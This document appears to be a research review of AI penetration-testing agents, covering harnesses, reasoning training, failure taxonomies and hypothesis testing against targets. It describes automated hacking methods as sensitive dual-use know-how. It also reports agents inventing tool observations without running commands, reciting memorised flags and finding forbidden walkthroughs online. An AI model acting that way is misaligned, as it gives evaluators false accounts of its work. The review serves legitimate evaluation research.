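# Planning, hypothesis generation and recovery from dead ends in AI hacking agents that use extended reasoning

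## What hacking agents do and what extended reasoning adds

A hacking agent is a language model that chooses and runs security tools in a loop to break into a test system. It automates penetration testing, in which testers attack an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Skilled testers are scarce, and Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, put the price of one comprehensive test at 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars. The scarcity and price explain much of the interest in automating the work.

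Some agents now run on reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to write a long chain of thought before they answer or act. One would expect this to help with hacking, because much of the difficulty is deciding what to try and when to stop trying it. Researchers use transcripts of an agent's visible reasoning, commands and tool output to check whether such a model jumps to conclusions less often, plans an attack better and leaves a failed approach sooner. They also check whether any gain on one machine also appears in a network of many.

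### One cycle of an agent

A language model only reads and writes text. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the commands that the model writes, returns the output and controls how much of the history the model receives. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, describe a cycle in which the agent executes an action, receives an observation, updates its internal state and selects the next action.

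The observation can be almost anything a tool prints. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, list scan results, log entries, source code, vulnerability advisories and screenshots among the inputs. In Bouchari and colleagues' harness, the "internal state" is a scratchpad, a growing text inside the prompt that holds the earlier reasoning, the commands and their output. The context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) limits the scratchpad's size, so when it grows too long the harness has the model summarise it. If the summary leaves out a password, the agent has to find it again. Even before the window fills, irrelevant output piles up in long runs until the reasoning degrades, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026).

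The same harness offers two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python scripts, and the model must give a reason for every call. A run ends when the agent outputs the secret string that proves success, declares the task unsolvable, or reaches 50 steps. In one published transcript, the agent confirmed at step 9 that it could view other customers' orders in a web shop, which was the planted weakness. It then sent six unrelated requests, guessing at pages that did not exist, before returning to the orders and finding the string at step 22.

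A single transcript also shows only one attempt, and the outcome can change from one attempt to the next. With the model GPT-5 and no further structure, Bouchari and colleagues' agent solved 19 of 30 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 12 in all three.

Some harnesses split planning, execution and summarising between separate copies of the model, each with its own context, while others use one model in a single loop for everything. Splitting the work does not guarantee better results. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, three single-agent designs ranked among the top six of 13 systems on easy and medium tasks.

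### The phases of a penetration test

The guide that Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) prepared for the US standards institute NIST divides a penetration test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Planning covers only permissions and goals, and the technical work happens in discovery and attack. Attack can lead back to discovery, because a successful break-in often yields only a partial foothold and some new information about what else is there. If a weakness proves impossible to exploit, the guide advises testers to try another.

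Research on agents usually cuts the technical part finer. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, use these phases:

- Reconnaissance: gathering information about the target.
- Enumeration: identifying its services and possible entry points.
- Exploitation: using a weakness to gain access.
- Post-exploitation: building on that access, through privilege escalation (obtaining higher permissions on the same host) or lateral movement (using access to one host to reach another).

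They describe a search that starts broad, covering everything exposed, and then goes deep along whatever looks promising. The tester keeps deciding which path to follow, when to abandon it and what a new discovery changes. A long chain of thought might plausibly help more with these decisions than with writing any one command.

### Puzzles, machines and ranges

The test environments behind this evidence differ widely in how many such decisions they require. The smallest are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security puzzles in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to obtain a secret string, the flag, as proof of success. A widely used set from the security company XBOW has 104 CTFs, all web applications, and Deng and colleagues say a typical solution takes one to three steps. Peng and colleagues note that a puzzle of this kind runs a single service in a single container. They consider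 it a fair test of specific techniques but a poor basis for claims about planning a complete attack.

In a single-machine test, the agent starts with no access to a machine and tries to gain full control of it. The machine runs a whole operating system, usually with several network services, and comes from a collection such as VulnHub or Hack The Box. The agent has to carry information from one phase into the next, but it never has to choose between hosts.

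Cyber ranges, simulated networks of several hosts built for attack exercises, add that choice. GOAD (Game of Active Directory) imitates a company's Windows network with five virtual machines in three administrative domains, and a successful attack on it requires a chain of five to ten steps. The Incalmo project built ten networks of 25 to 50 hosts each. On a range, the agent must remember which credentials work where, and a break-in that doesn't directly advance the attack may still yield useful login details. Peng and colleagues also count two narrower kinds of test, one for exploiting known vulnerabilities and one for single phases of an attack, such as privilege escalation.

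Puzzle designers guarantee a solution, usually by a single path, but Deng and colleagues note that a real system may have no exploitable weakness. Giving up can therefore be correct on a live network, whereas on a puzzle it always means missing a solution, even if it is sometimes a sensible way to save resources.

### How reasoning training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the clearest public description of reasoning training. The company DeepSeek took a model that had not been tuned on worked examples and trained it on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares final answers to mathematics questions with the known answers and runs solutions to coding questions against test cases.

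For each question the model writes a group of 16 answers, each consisting of a chain of thought and a final result. Each answer earns a reward for a correct result and a reward for putting the reasoning and the result in the right format. No one grades the reasoning itself. The training algorithm then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

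Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $A_i$, its advantage, is the number of standard deviations by which that reward is above or below the group's mean. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct. Counting 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the correct answers, including their chains of thought, more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. Two further terms keep each update small. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference in correctness to learn from, so the useful questions are those the model solves some of the time.

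The reasoning chains grew steadily over 10,400 training steps even though nothing in this procedure rewards length, presumably because the model is more often correct when it checks its answer and tries an alternative. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the word "wait" became more frequent in the model's reflections, which is one sign of backtracking. The chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the released model DeepSeek added example dialogues, a reward for keeping to one language and further training towards human preferences. Developers may therefore have shaped the visible text partly to please readers, which matters when judging a model's reasoning from its transcripts.

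A flag is as easy to check as a numerical answer, so developers can apply the same training recipe to hacking as to mathematics. Peng and colleagues describe one system, Pentest-R1, that did so in two stages. But a mathematics question does not change or return information while the model works on it, so whether habits learned on such questions carry over to a target that responds needs to be measured.

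### Three meanings of "extended reasoning"

The phrase covers at least three different things, and studies are not always careful about which one they changed.

- Training: whether the model has been through reinforcement learning of the kind above.
- Thinking per action: how much text the model writes before it acts. In some models a setting, the thinking mode, switches the long chain on or off.
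- Length of the run: how many actions the agent may take before the harness stops it.

Replacing one model with another tends to change several things at once. When Bouchari and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in the same harness, the number of solved puzzles rose from 9 to 19 of 30. They credit stronger reasoning and planning, and they may be right. Longer runs can't explain the gain, since the limit stayed at 50 steps and the average number of steps fell from 36.7 to 31.6. But the newer model also differs in what it learned about software, and Deng and colleagues list security knowledge and reliable tool use among the things that improve from one generation of models to the next. Either could account for some of the ten extra puzzles without any better planning. For their later experiments, Deng and colleagues picked models with a thinking mode so that they could compare extended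 reasoning under controlled conditions. That design is much cleaner because it holds training and knowledge fixed, though it measures only what thinking adds to a model already trained for it.

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of more thinking and more acting in web browsing, not security. They prompted one small model either to think again before each action or, when it signalled that it had finished, to reconsider and keep acting. For the same number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), more acting helped more than more thinking.

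Longer reasoning reduces the number of actions an agent can take only if both count toward the same limit. For example, if a run has a budget of 200,000 tokens for thoughts and tool output, and each cycle uses 1,000 tokens of each, the agent can take 100 actions, ignoring the tokens needed to reread the history. If it uses 7,000 tokens of thought per cycle instead, it can take only 25. If the run is limited to 50 actions with no token budget, longer thoughts don't reduce the number of actions, so a comparison under that limit will overstate their benefit.

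### Changing an idea and changing course

A model can propose an attack in its chain of thought, notice a flaw and drop the idea, using some tokens but leaving the target unchanged. Carrying out an attack, however, can alter the target's security state or put a system out of operation, as NIST warns human testers. If an agent backtracks to an earlier choice after a failed action, the target may not return to its earlier state. For example, the action may have locked an account or crashed a service.

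A failed action usually gives the agent new information, though. Shen and colleagues write that thinking for longer "simply reorganizes information that the agent already has", while every action can bring in more. Catching an error in one's own reasoning is therefore a different skill from learning from the result of an action, and the "wait" in a mathematics solution is evidence only of the first. A model could be very good at catching its own reasoning errors and still misread a tool's output, or keep trying a tactic that the output has already ruled out.

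In the worst case, an agent's reasoning replaces action entirely. Peng and colleagues recount a finding from the developers of EnIGMA, a puzzle-solving agent, that the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented "observation" in a single response, without running anything. This happened in 38.4% of the runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on one set of puzzles. Such a transcript can look like excellent planning, but in some of the model's runs the solution seems to have come from training data.

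### A login page with three possible weaknesses

A made-up example shows how the pieces fit together. An agent faces a login page, and the flag is on the account page behind it. The first action loads the login page. The output contains the name of the software, a form, and a warning that five failed logins will lock the account. From this the agent forms three hypotheses, each a guess about where the target is weak together with what would follow if the guess were right:

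- The standard password from installation still works. If so, one login with it succeeds.
- The form passes its input to the database unchecked. If so, malformed input should get a different response from a wrong password.
- The server checks the login only on the front page. If so, a direct request for the account page returns it.

Suppose the agent gives these hypotheses odds of 50%, 30% and 20%, and exactly one is true, as in a puzzle. Each test takes about one request, so the agent plans to test them in order of likelihood. While writing the plan, the model considers trying a long list of common passwords, then rereads the warning about the lock and drops the idea. This revision takes a sentence or two in the chain of thought.

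The standard password fails. The agent now gives a 60% probability to the form being vulnerable and 40% to the account page being open. It has also made one failed login, which further reasoning can't undo. Next it submits malformed input and gets the same message as for a wrong password. Suppose that a vulnerable form would have reacted differently four times in five. The form hypothesis then keeps a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 against 0.4 for the open account page, or 23% against 77%. At this dead end, varying the input and trying again would be defensible, but the account page is now much more likely to work. The agent requests the page directly and finds the flag.

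On a live system, the calculation needs a fourth possibility, that there is no weakness at all. If that possibility starts at 50% and the other three are halved, the same two failures raise it to about 79%. One more request still takes little enough effort to be worth making. After that, stopping would be reasonable, although it would have been a mistake on the puzzle.

An agent doesn't have to do this arithmetic explicitly, but if it never wrote down the second and third hypotheses, it has nothing to switch to when the password fails. It can give up with most of its budget unused, or keep guessing passwords until the fifth failure locks the account.

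## How researchers classify failures in agent transcripts

Two people reading the same transcript could give different reasons for an agent's failure. If an agent guesses passwords until the login page locks the account, one reader might call it premature commitment, which means settling on one line of attack before looking for alternatives. The other might say the agent forgot the page's warning about the lock, which appeared at the start. Claims about why hacking agents fail rest on many such judgements, which researchers tally in tables of causes.

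### From transcripts to categories

An analysis starts with a sample of failed runs. Deng and colleagues took 40 from each of five harnesses, for a total of 200. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had only 56 in *MazeRunner* and read them all.

To categorise failures, Deng and colleagues used open coding, in which readers start without a list of causes and create categories as they notice recurring patterns. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, used a similar method on 900 transcripts of agents working with files, spreadsheets and databases. One pattern Roig found was that agents acted without looking first, such as by guessing how a database was organised instead of inspecting it.

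Two researchers on Deng and colleagues' team labelled the runs independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They don't report how often they agreed beforehand. Li and colleagues, who also coded by hand, give no measure of agreement either. The customary one is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

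Here $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder labels half of the runs premature, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so many researchers give some of the work to a language model. For *Beyond True or False* (2026), a study of faulty reasoning in vulnerability reports, people wrote 12 categories from a sample of 400 cases, and GPT-5 then applied them to 2,846. The transcripts behind *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark on finding physical laws, often ran to more than 10,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised each failed run and then classified the summary, so the classification misses anything the summary left out. Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of the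 two agents being diagnosed.

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge hacking runs. The model compared a summary of each run with a summary of an expert's written solution and scored the run on six criteria. Failed runs scored about as well as successful ones on reconnaissance and on understanding the weakness, but much lower on exploitation, efficiency and adaptability. If these scores are accurate, they suggest that the trouble comes after the agent has understood its target. However, a judge that has seen the expert's solution may rate a run as inflexible simply because the run didn't reach that solution. It may also mark down a valid route that the expert didn't take. Li and colleagues mention that a recent model, Kimi K3, found attack paths missing from the standard solutions.

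Researchers can measure how far to trust such a judge. Beesetty (2026) did so in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, using mathematics problems in eleven languages. The failure studied was noticing a necessary detail and then dropping or misusing it. The judge and native speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer showed this failure (0.09). The category itself was usable, since two sets of human readers agreed with each other at 0.66 on the cases they could decide. When Beesetty gave the judge the same instructions as the humans, its agreement with the second set of readers rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Most of the gap therefore came from the prompt, so a different prompt would have produced a different table of causes from the same transcripts.

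### Three tables of causes

*PentestGPT* (2023) sorted the causes of failure in 195 trials, though its count is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard directed attacks on 13 practice machines, while a human tester carried out whatever the model proposed and reported the results back.

| Cause | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the context of the session | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
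| Gave a false command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlocked | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread scan output | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not craft a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

The causes add up to 285, so some trials must have had more than one. Lost context was the most common, which fits the small context windows of the time. The models also tended to pursue whatever had come up most recently and neglect earlier findings. GPT-4 had fewer failures than GPT-3.5 in every row except the last. GPT-4 completed 95 of 182 sub-tasks, against 42 for GPT-3.5, so it probably reached the point of needing an exploit more often.

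Deng and colleagues studied newer models and divided failures into two groups. In a capability gap, the agent states the right approach but lacks the tool or gets the commands wrong. In a complexity barrier, the agent has already used its tools successfully in the same run, yet it fails to find its way through the task. The shares add up to 100%, so each run apparently received one label:

- Capability gaps, 42%: missing tools or wrong syntax (26%), and misread output or missing knowledge (16%).
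- Complexity barriers, 58%: forgetting earlier findings (18%), premature commitment (16%), reconnaissance that never turned into an attack (12%), and attack chains that broke between stages (12%).

The balance between capability gaps and complexity barriers depends heavily on the target. Capability gaps were 68% of the failures on XBOW's short web puzzles, while complexity barriers were 79% of those on the five-host GOAD network. The overall split therefore depends partly on how many runs were sampled from each. Capability gaps account for 84 of the 200 runs. If they make up 68% of the web failures, at most about 124 of the runs can have come from web puzzles, although these puzzles were 104 of the 118 targets. In a sample proportional to the number of targets, most failures would have been capability gaps, reversing the overall result.

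Deng and colleagues also tested their capability-gap label by removing the supposed cause of failure. They gave the original PentestGPT agent the tool documentation and instructions it lacked, and its completion rate on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%. They take this as confirmation of the label. The result does show that documentation helps, but the gain is only about 15% of the tasks the agent had been failing, far below the 68% of failures labelled as capability gaps. A fuller set of tools later raised the completion rate of another of their agents from 54% to 68%, a gain equal to 30% of its failures. Other tools might have fixed more runs, and some runs labelled as capability gaps probably had a second problem that would have appeared later.

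Li and colleagues chose ten Hack The Box machines released between February and April 2026, after their models' training data ended. They ran three harnesses with two models each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and allowed every run up to 20 million tokens. Of the 60 runs, 56 failed to gain full control of the machine. The coders could give a run several causes, and they assigned a total of 74 labels. The table below converts the published percentages into numbers of runs. MazeRunner is the team's own harness, Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent, and PentestGPT v2 is the agent that Deng and colleagues built after their failure analysis.

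| Cause | MazeRunner (17 of 20 failed) | Claude Code (20 of 20) | PentestGPT v2 (19 of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning error | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Forgotten clue | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Premature abandonment | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Exploit or script failed | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Could not find needed information | 1 | 1 | 0 |

MazeRunner made fewer planning errors but failed more often because an exploit or script didn't work. Li and colleagues suggest that better planning helped more of its runs reach the stage where exploits matter, but they warn that they did not test this explanation. The pattern resembles GPT-4's extra exploit failures in 2023. The results also call for caution because the team classified failures from its own harness and two rivals, describes no blinding, and had designed MazeRunner specifically to fix planning errors and forgotten clues.

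Similar names in these tables cover different behaviour. Li and colleagues use "premature abandonment" when an agent has found a viable path but stops the run or switches away too soon. Premature commitment in Deng and colleagues' scheme is almost the opposite fault, and their table has no row for giving up. Li and colleagues would count an agent that picks a wrong path and never recovers as a planning error, whether it chose too hastily or just badly. So the 16% in one table and the 12 of 56 runs in the other don't measure the same behaviour.

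### Shares and rates

Suppose an old model fails 80 of 100 tasks, 40 of them because it drew a conclusion too early. A new model fails only 20 of the same tasks, 10 of them for that reason. A table of causes shows 50% for both models, as though nothing had changed. But the old model made the mistake on 40% of all tasks and the new one on 10%. The two kinds of figure are related as follows:

$$\text{rate per task} = \text{share of failures} \times \text{failure rate}$$

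For the old model that is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for the new one 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The share can even rise while the behaviour improves. If 14 of the new model's 20 failures had been premature conclusions, the share would have risen to 70%, but the rate would still have fallen to 14%.

Researchers sometimes confuse a failure type's share of all failures with how often it occurs. Deng and colleagues write that a planner that estimates each path's difficulty reduced complexity barriers from 58% to 27% and left the rate of capability gaps unchanged. These figures make sense as percentages of the original number of failures, but not of the remaining failures, because the two groups would then have to add up to 100%. For every 100 original failures, 42 capability gaps and 27 complexity barriers would remain, so barriers would still make up 39% of what is left. The distinction hardly matters in Li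 and colleagues' table, since nearly every run failed.

Even when researchers divide by all tasks, a stronger model's remaining failures come from a harder set of tasks. Deng and colleagues found that complexity barriers cause 32% of web failures and 79% of network failures. If those shares held in a test with 80 web puzzles and 20 network tasks, an old model that failed 60 web puzzles and all 20 network tasks would hit about 35 complexity barriers in 80 failures, or 44%. A new model that failed 10 web puzzles and 15 network tasks would hit about 15 in 25, or 60%. The number of complexity barriers would have fallen from 35 to 15, with the same mix of causes within each kind of task, but their higher share would make poor planning look like a bigger problem. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing models on tasks of the same depth, as Deng and colleagues do for harnesses taken together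 but not for individual models.

### One run, several causes

Forcing every run into one category creates errors that can look like findings about the models. In Beesetty's study, 50.1% of failures had evidence for more than one category, and the program assigned whichever matching category it tested first. Reversing the order of two tests changed the most common failure in 11 of 12 models. Across all possible orders, the main category's share ranged from 26% to 76%.

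The locked account poses the same problem. Coders would file the run under forgetting if they first asked whether the agent forgot something, but under premature commitment if they first asked whether it considered alternatives. Deng and colleagues settled such cases by discussion. That may well be more sensible than a fixed order, but the reader can't tell how much the 18% and the 16% would change under another reasonable rule. Beesetty recommends publishing how often labels occur together, repeating the count in a different order, checking the labels against independent readers and tracing systematic disagreements to individual items.

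Li and colleagues let labels overlap, so they don't have to choose a single label for each failed run. But their counts are small, which makes it hard to compare models. Premature abandonment appears in 9 of 28 failed runs with Sonnet 4.5 and in 3 of 28 with DeepSeek-V3.2. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in ten even if both models were equally prone to premature abandonment.

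Some failures come from infrastructure errors rather than the agent's decisions. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs, 100 for each of four models. The researchers had earlier reported refusals by Claude, but according to the logs, these were provider errors in which an overloaded server rejected the calls. Such errors account for all 39 of Claude's failures in the final count.

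Running out of budget is an ambiguous label too. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that work out what a compiled program does, attributes 85% of one Claude model's failures and 95% of another's to the budget. The label describes how a run ended but not why, since an agent can run out of budget while making steady progress or after spending hours varying a tactic that has already failed. The researchers therefore gave the budget-limited models more budget and told a model that often quit not to give up. If a run succeeds after such a change, the label was at least partly right.

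Coders also know the outcome of the run they are labeling. In the login example, trying the standard password first was the best choice at 50%, even though it failed. A coder who has read the solution could easily mark it as a planning error. A table of failures alone cannot establish that a habit such as committing early is harmful, since successful agents may commit just as early and happen to be right. Comparing solved with unsolved runs is more informative. In *Reveree*, 49% of solved runs and 19% of unsolved ones reached the stage of extracting the constraints that the right answer must satisfy.

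### Memorised solutions and hidden reasoning

That comparison reversed on one set of tasks, puzzles from the public competition picoCTF. There, unsolved runs reached nearly every stage of analysis more often than solved ones (95% against 77% at one stage). Memorisation appears to explain this, since the models could produce some flags from the task description alone, without analysing the program. Someone classifying the transcripts would therefore see some agents succeed after skipping the analysis.

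Li and colleagues also noticed models recognising older practice targets and recalling the known solutions. They allege that the evaluation of PentestGPT v2 let the agent find walkthroughs on the internet, and they got much weaker results with the same agent on their new machines. Deng and colleagues had kept walkthroughs out of the agent's own knowledge base, but they concede that public solutions to their older machines may have inflated the scores. Li's team is a competitor, but its account of the problem is specific. It found leakage in at least two runs of the rival harnesses, even though it had banned walkthroughs, and it discarded everything those agents did afterwards.

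Memorised solutions raise an agent's success rate and also remove tasks on which it might have planned badly from the sample used to tabulate causes of failure. A model trained on more walkthroughs will therefore seem to plan better.

Transcripts can also contain too little, because providers of commercial reasoning models may withhold the chain of thought or return only a summary. Suppose a model considers three hypotheses, rejects two for good reasons and acts on the third. If the chain of thought is hidden, the coder sees only the action and may record premature commitment. The coder would credit a model without extended reasoning for the same deliberation, because it would appear in the visible text. A summary could also make a disorganized search look deliberate. Missing reasoning especially affects the coding of capability gaps, which by definition require the agent to have stated the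 right approach before failing to carry it out.

### Reasoning models in the failure counts

None of the three hacking tables compares the causes of failure with and without extended reasoning. *PentestGPT* predates reasoning models. Deng and colleagues don't divide their 200 coded runs by model, and their later comparison of thinking modes reports only how much the agents completed. Li and colleagues give figures for each model, but Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 come from different companies and differ in far more than their reasoning. Roig ran all three models with thinking switched off. Roig thinks DeepSeek V3.1 was the most reliable of them because of reinforcement learning after the main training. The evidence is that it scored better than an older model with the same architecture, but the 900 transcripts include none from that older model.

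Outside hacking, *PetriBench* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. It tests reasoning about systems whose state keeps changing and, for models with adjustable reasoning effort, breaks down the causes of 2,960 failures by effort level. One model drafted the failure categories without knowing which AI system had produced each failure, a person reduced them to five, and a fresh copy of the model then reclassified every case.

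The same could be done for hacking with little extra computing. Deng and colleagues did 10,620 runs for about $2,760, half with thinking mode on and half with it off, using the same targets and harnesses. Coders who didn't know the setting could label a sample from each half, including successful runs, and divide the count for each label by the total number of runs in that sample.

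## Forming and testing hypotheses about a target

A hypothesis about a target often starts with something unexpected in a tool's output. Suppose nine pages of a website load in a tenth of a second and another takes two seconds. The slow page may pass the visitor's input to a large database search, which would make it worth probing, or the server may have been busy at that moment. The agent can test this by alternating between the slow page and a fast one, since a busy server would slow down both. If only the one page stays slow, the agent can drop the busy-server explanation and look into the database search. Immediately reloading the slow page alone wouldn't help much, because it would probably be slow under either explanation.

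In this cycle, an agent notices an anomaly, proposes possible explanations, chooses the test that best separates them, and revises its explanations. It can fail at any step. The "forgotten clue" in Li and colleagues' table describes an agent that loses track of the anomaly, while an agent that commits prematurely never proposes a second explanation.

In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, describes the failure to keep this cycle going as the models' core weakness in open-ended environments. In late 2025, models were good at writing commands and reading logs but struggled to work out which condition to test next. The newest ones could sometimes recover from simple dead ends. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, since Irregular publishes no counts of such failures. It does publish the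 models' success rate on its hard private puzzles, which rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% a few months later.

### Bayes' rule and repeated failure

Bayes' rule gives the exact size of a revision. For two competing hypotheses and a test result $E$, its odds form is:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The odds between two hypotheses after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the result was equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the agent has learned nothing about which is right. Reloading only the slow page gives a ratio close to 1.

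For a worked example, suppose an agent has obtained a password hash, the scrambled form in which a website stores a password. It considers two ways in, exactly one of which will work:

- Weak password: the password is common, so the agent can crack the hash by scrambling lists of common passwords until one matches.
- Careless check: the password is strong, but the site's code misreads this particular hash and would accept something else in its place.

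The agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the weak password. Each cracking attempt uses a fresh list, which would contain a weak password one time in five. An attempt therefore fails with probability 0.8 if the password is weak and with certainty if it is strong. After $n$ failures the odds are:

$$\frac{P(\text{weak password})}{P(\text{careless check})} = 4 \times 0.8^n$$

After three failures, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. After seven, they are 0.84 to 1, so the careless check is now the more likely explanation. After 47, they are about 1 to 9,000.

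But a sensible agent would test the less likely explanation first instead of waiting for the seventh failure. At the start, one cracking attempt has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance of success, while trying to exploit the careless check has a 20% chance if a single login is enough. The time that cracking takes is another reason to try the login first.

The result depends on how much each failure reveals. Real word lists overlap, and an attempt that mostly repeats earlier guesses would fail whichever explanation was right. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of finding a weak password, 47 failures would still leave the odds at about 1.5 to 1 in favour of a weak password. But the next attempt would have only about a 1% chance of success, against 39% for the login, so the agent would do better to test the login even though a weak password was still the more likely explanation.

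If the agent never listed the careless check, its probability is in effect zero, and no number of failures will raise it.

### The Falafel machine

Deng and colleagues describe a real run much like this example. The target was Falafel, a Hack The Box machine rated "hard". The original PentestGPT extracted the password hashes and then tried 47 times to crack them, using various word lists and rules. It never considered logging in without the password, which was possible because the administrator's hash had an unusual form that the site's own code would misread.

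Deng and colleagues argue that the long history in the context window kept the model from going back to the form of the hash. That could explain why the model was still missing the clue after 47 attempts, but it hardly explains why the model missed it before the first attempt, when there was much less history to read.

Their newer agent, PentestGPT v2, also began by trying to crack the hashes. Its harness keeps a difficulty score for each line of attack, and repeated failures raised the score until the agent looked for other ways to log in. A search of the harness's knowledge base for hashes of that form then returned a document on the misreading. So the score determined when the agent looked for another hypothesis, but the hypothesis came from the knowledge base. Across the 13 machines in the benchmark, the newer agent explored an average of 7.8 lines of attack, compared with 3.2 for the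 older one.

A library can't supply a hypothesis that nobody has written down. PentestGPT v2 took over 12 of 13 machines. The exception, PlayerTwo, runs a game with its own undocumented network protocol. The agent identified the service correctly, tested it three times with malformed data, and then dropped the idea because the difficulty score had risen too high. The first few probes of an unknown protocol will probably fail even if the protocol is the way in, so by Bayes' rule three failures should barely have changed the odds, and the agent should have kept testing. The score counts failures but doesn't account for how likely they were.

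Agents also need to judge whether a result is genuine. *ATOBench* (2026) tests this with 225 pairs of runs against a practice web shop. The target responds normally in one run of each pair, and in the other the benchmark alters a response to mislead the agent. Comparing the two final reports shows how much the false response affects the agent's conclusions. All five models run at a high reasoning setting, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

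### Explaining why an exploit fails

An agent that has found a flaw still needs hypotheses, because when an attempt to use the flaw fails, it has to work out why. Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama separated finding the flaw from working out why an attempt failed in *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster at a 2026 IEEE security conference. Binary exploitation means taking control of a compiled program, usually by corrupting its memory. The researchers tested two agents on 28 puzzles from competitions held after the models' training data ended, and gave each agent up to three one-hour attempts. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.3.

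| Stage reached in at least one attempt | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Showed that the flaw could be triggered | 26 | 26 |
| Learned the memory addresses it needed | 15 | 18 |
| Obtained the flag | 11 | 16 |

Most failed runs in *Reveree*, by contrast, ended before the agent had worked out what the program required. Here the sharp drop comes when the agent has to find memory addresses, which the operating system randomises so that an attacker can't know them in advance. In some runs the agent skipped this stage, tried to take control of the program straight away and crashed it, then had to redesign the exploit from scratch.

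Other runs failed because of damage the agent itself had caused. On one puzzle, Claude Code triggered the flaw correctly, but this corrupted the records the program uses to manage its memory, and every later step failed. The agent didn't recognise the cause and kept retrying the same approach, as though only a mistake in the later steps could explain the failures. Inspecting the memory records would have shown whether damage from the first step was the cause, and Fujiwara and colleagues recommend giving agents a way to make such checks.

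They also reran the unsolved puzzles with a two-hour limit. The number solved rose from 11 to 16 for Claude Code and from 16 to 23 for Codex CLI, although some of that gain may come from having another try. On eight of the hardest puzzles, they gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts, and the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. The agent had already seen everything in the logs, so it had probably left useful evidence unused in the failed runs. However, these puzzles are small programs that are certain to contain a flaw, and in production software, finding the flaw may be the harder part.

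### One hypothesis per run

Glazunov and Brand (2024) built Project Naptime at Google to find memory flaws in C and C++ programs. They had hoped that a model would consider several distinct hypotheses within one run, but found this "highly inefficient". Instead, they started many independent runs of up to 16 steps each and had a program check every proposed solution. A run could then commit early to one hypothesis without much harm, because another run might pursue a different one.

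On one set of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored much higher in one run where they could test their ideas than in 20 tries where they could not. With tools and written reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 out of 1 with one run and 1.00 with ten, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.40 and 0.96. The benchmark's original set-up allowed neither tools nor written reasoning, and with 20 tries the models scored only 0.20 and 0.02. On a harder set, after an unintended shortcut was removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with one run, 0.51 with ten and 0.55 with 20, so the second ten runs added little.

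Repeated runs can't find a hypothesis the model never produces. Each run also needs a fresh copy of the target, which a live network doesn't offer. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents still explore randomly in this way instead of deliberately seeking out what they don't know.

Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found a previously unknown flaw in the database software SQLite in 2024. Willison stresses in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that language models are well suited to looking for variants of reported flaws. The reported flaw then serves as the starting hypothesis, which is a weaker form of the help an agent gets when researchers tell it which flaws exist.

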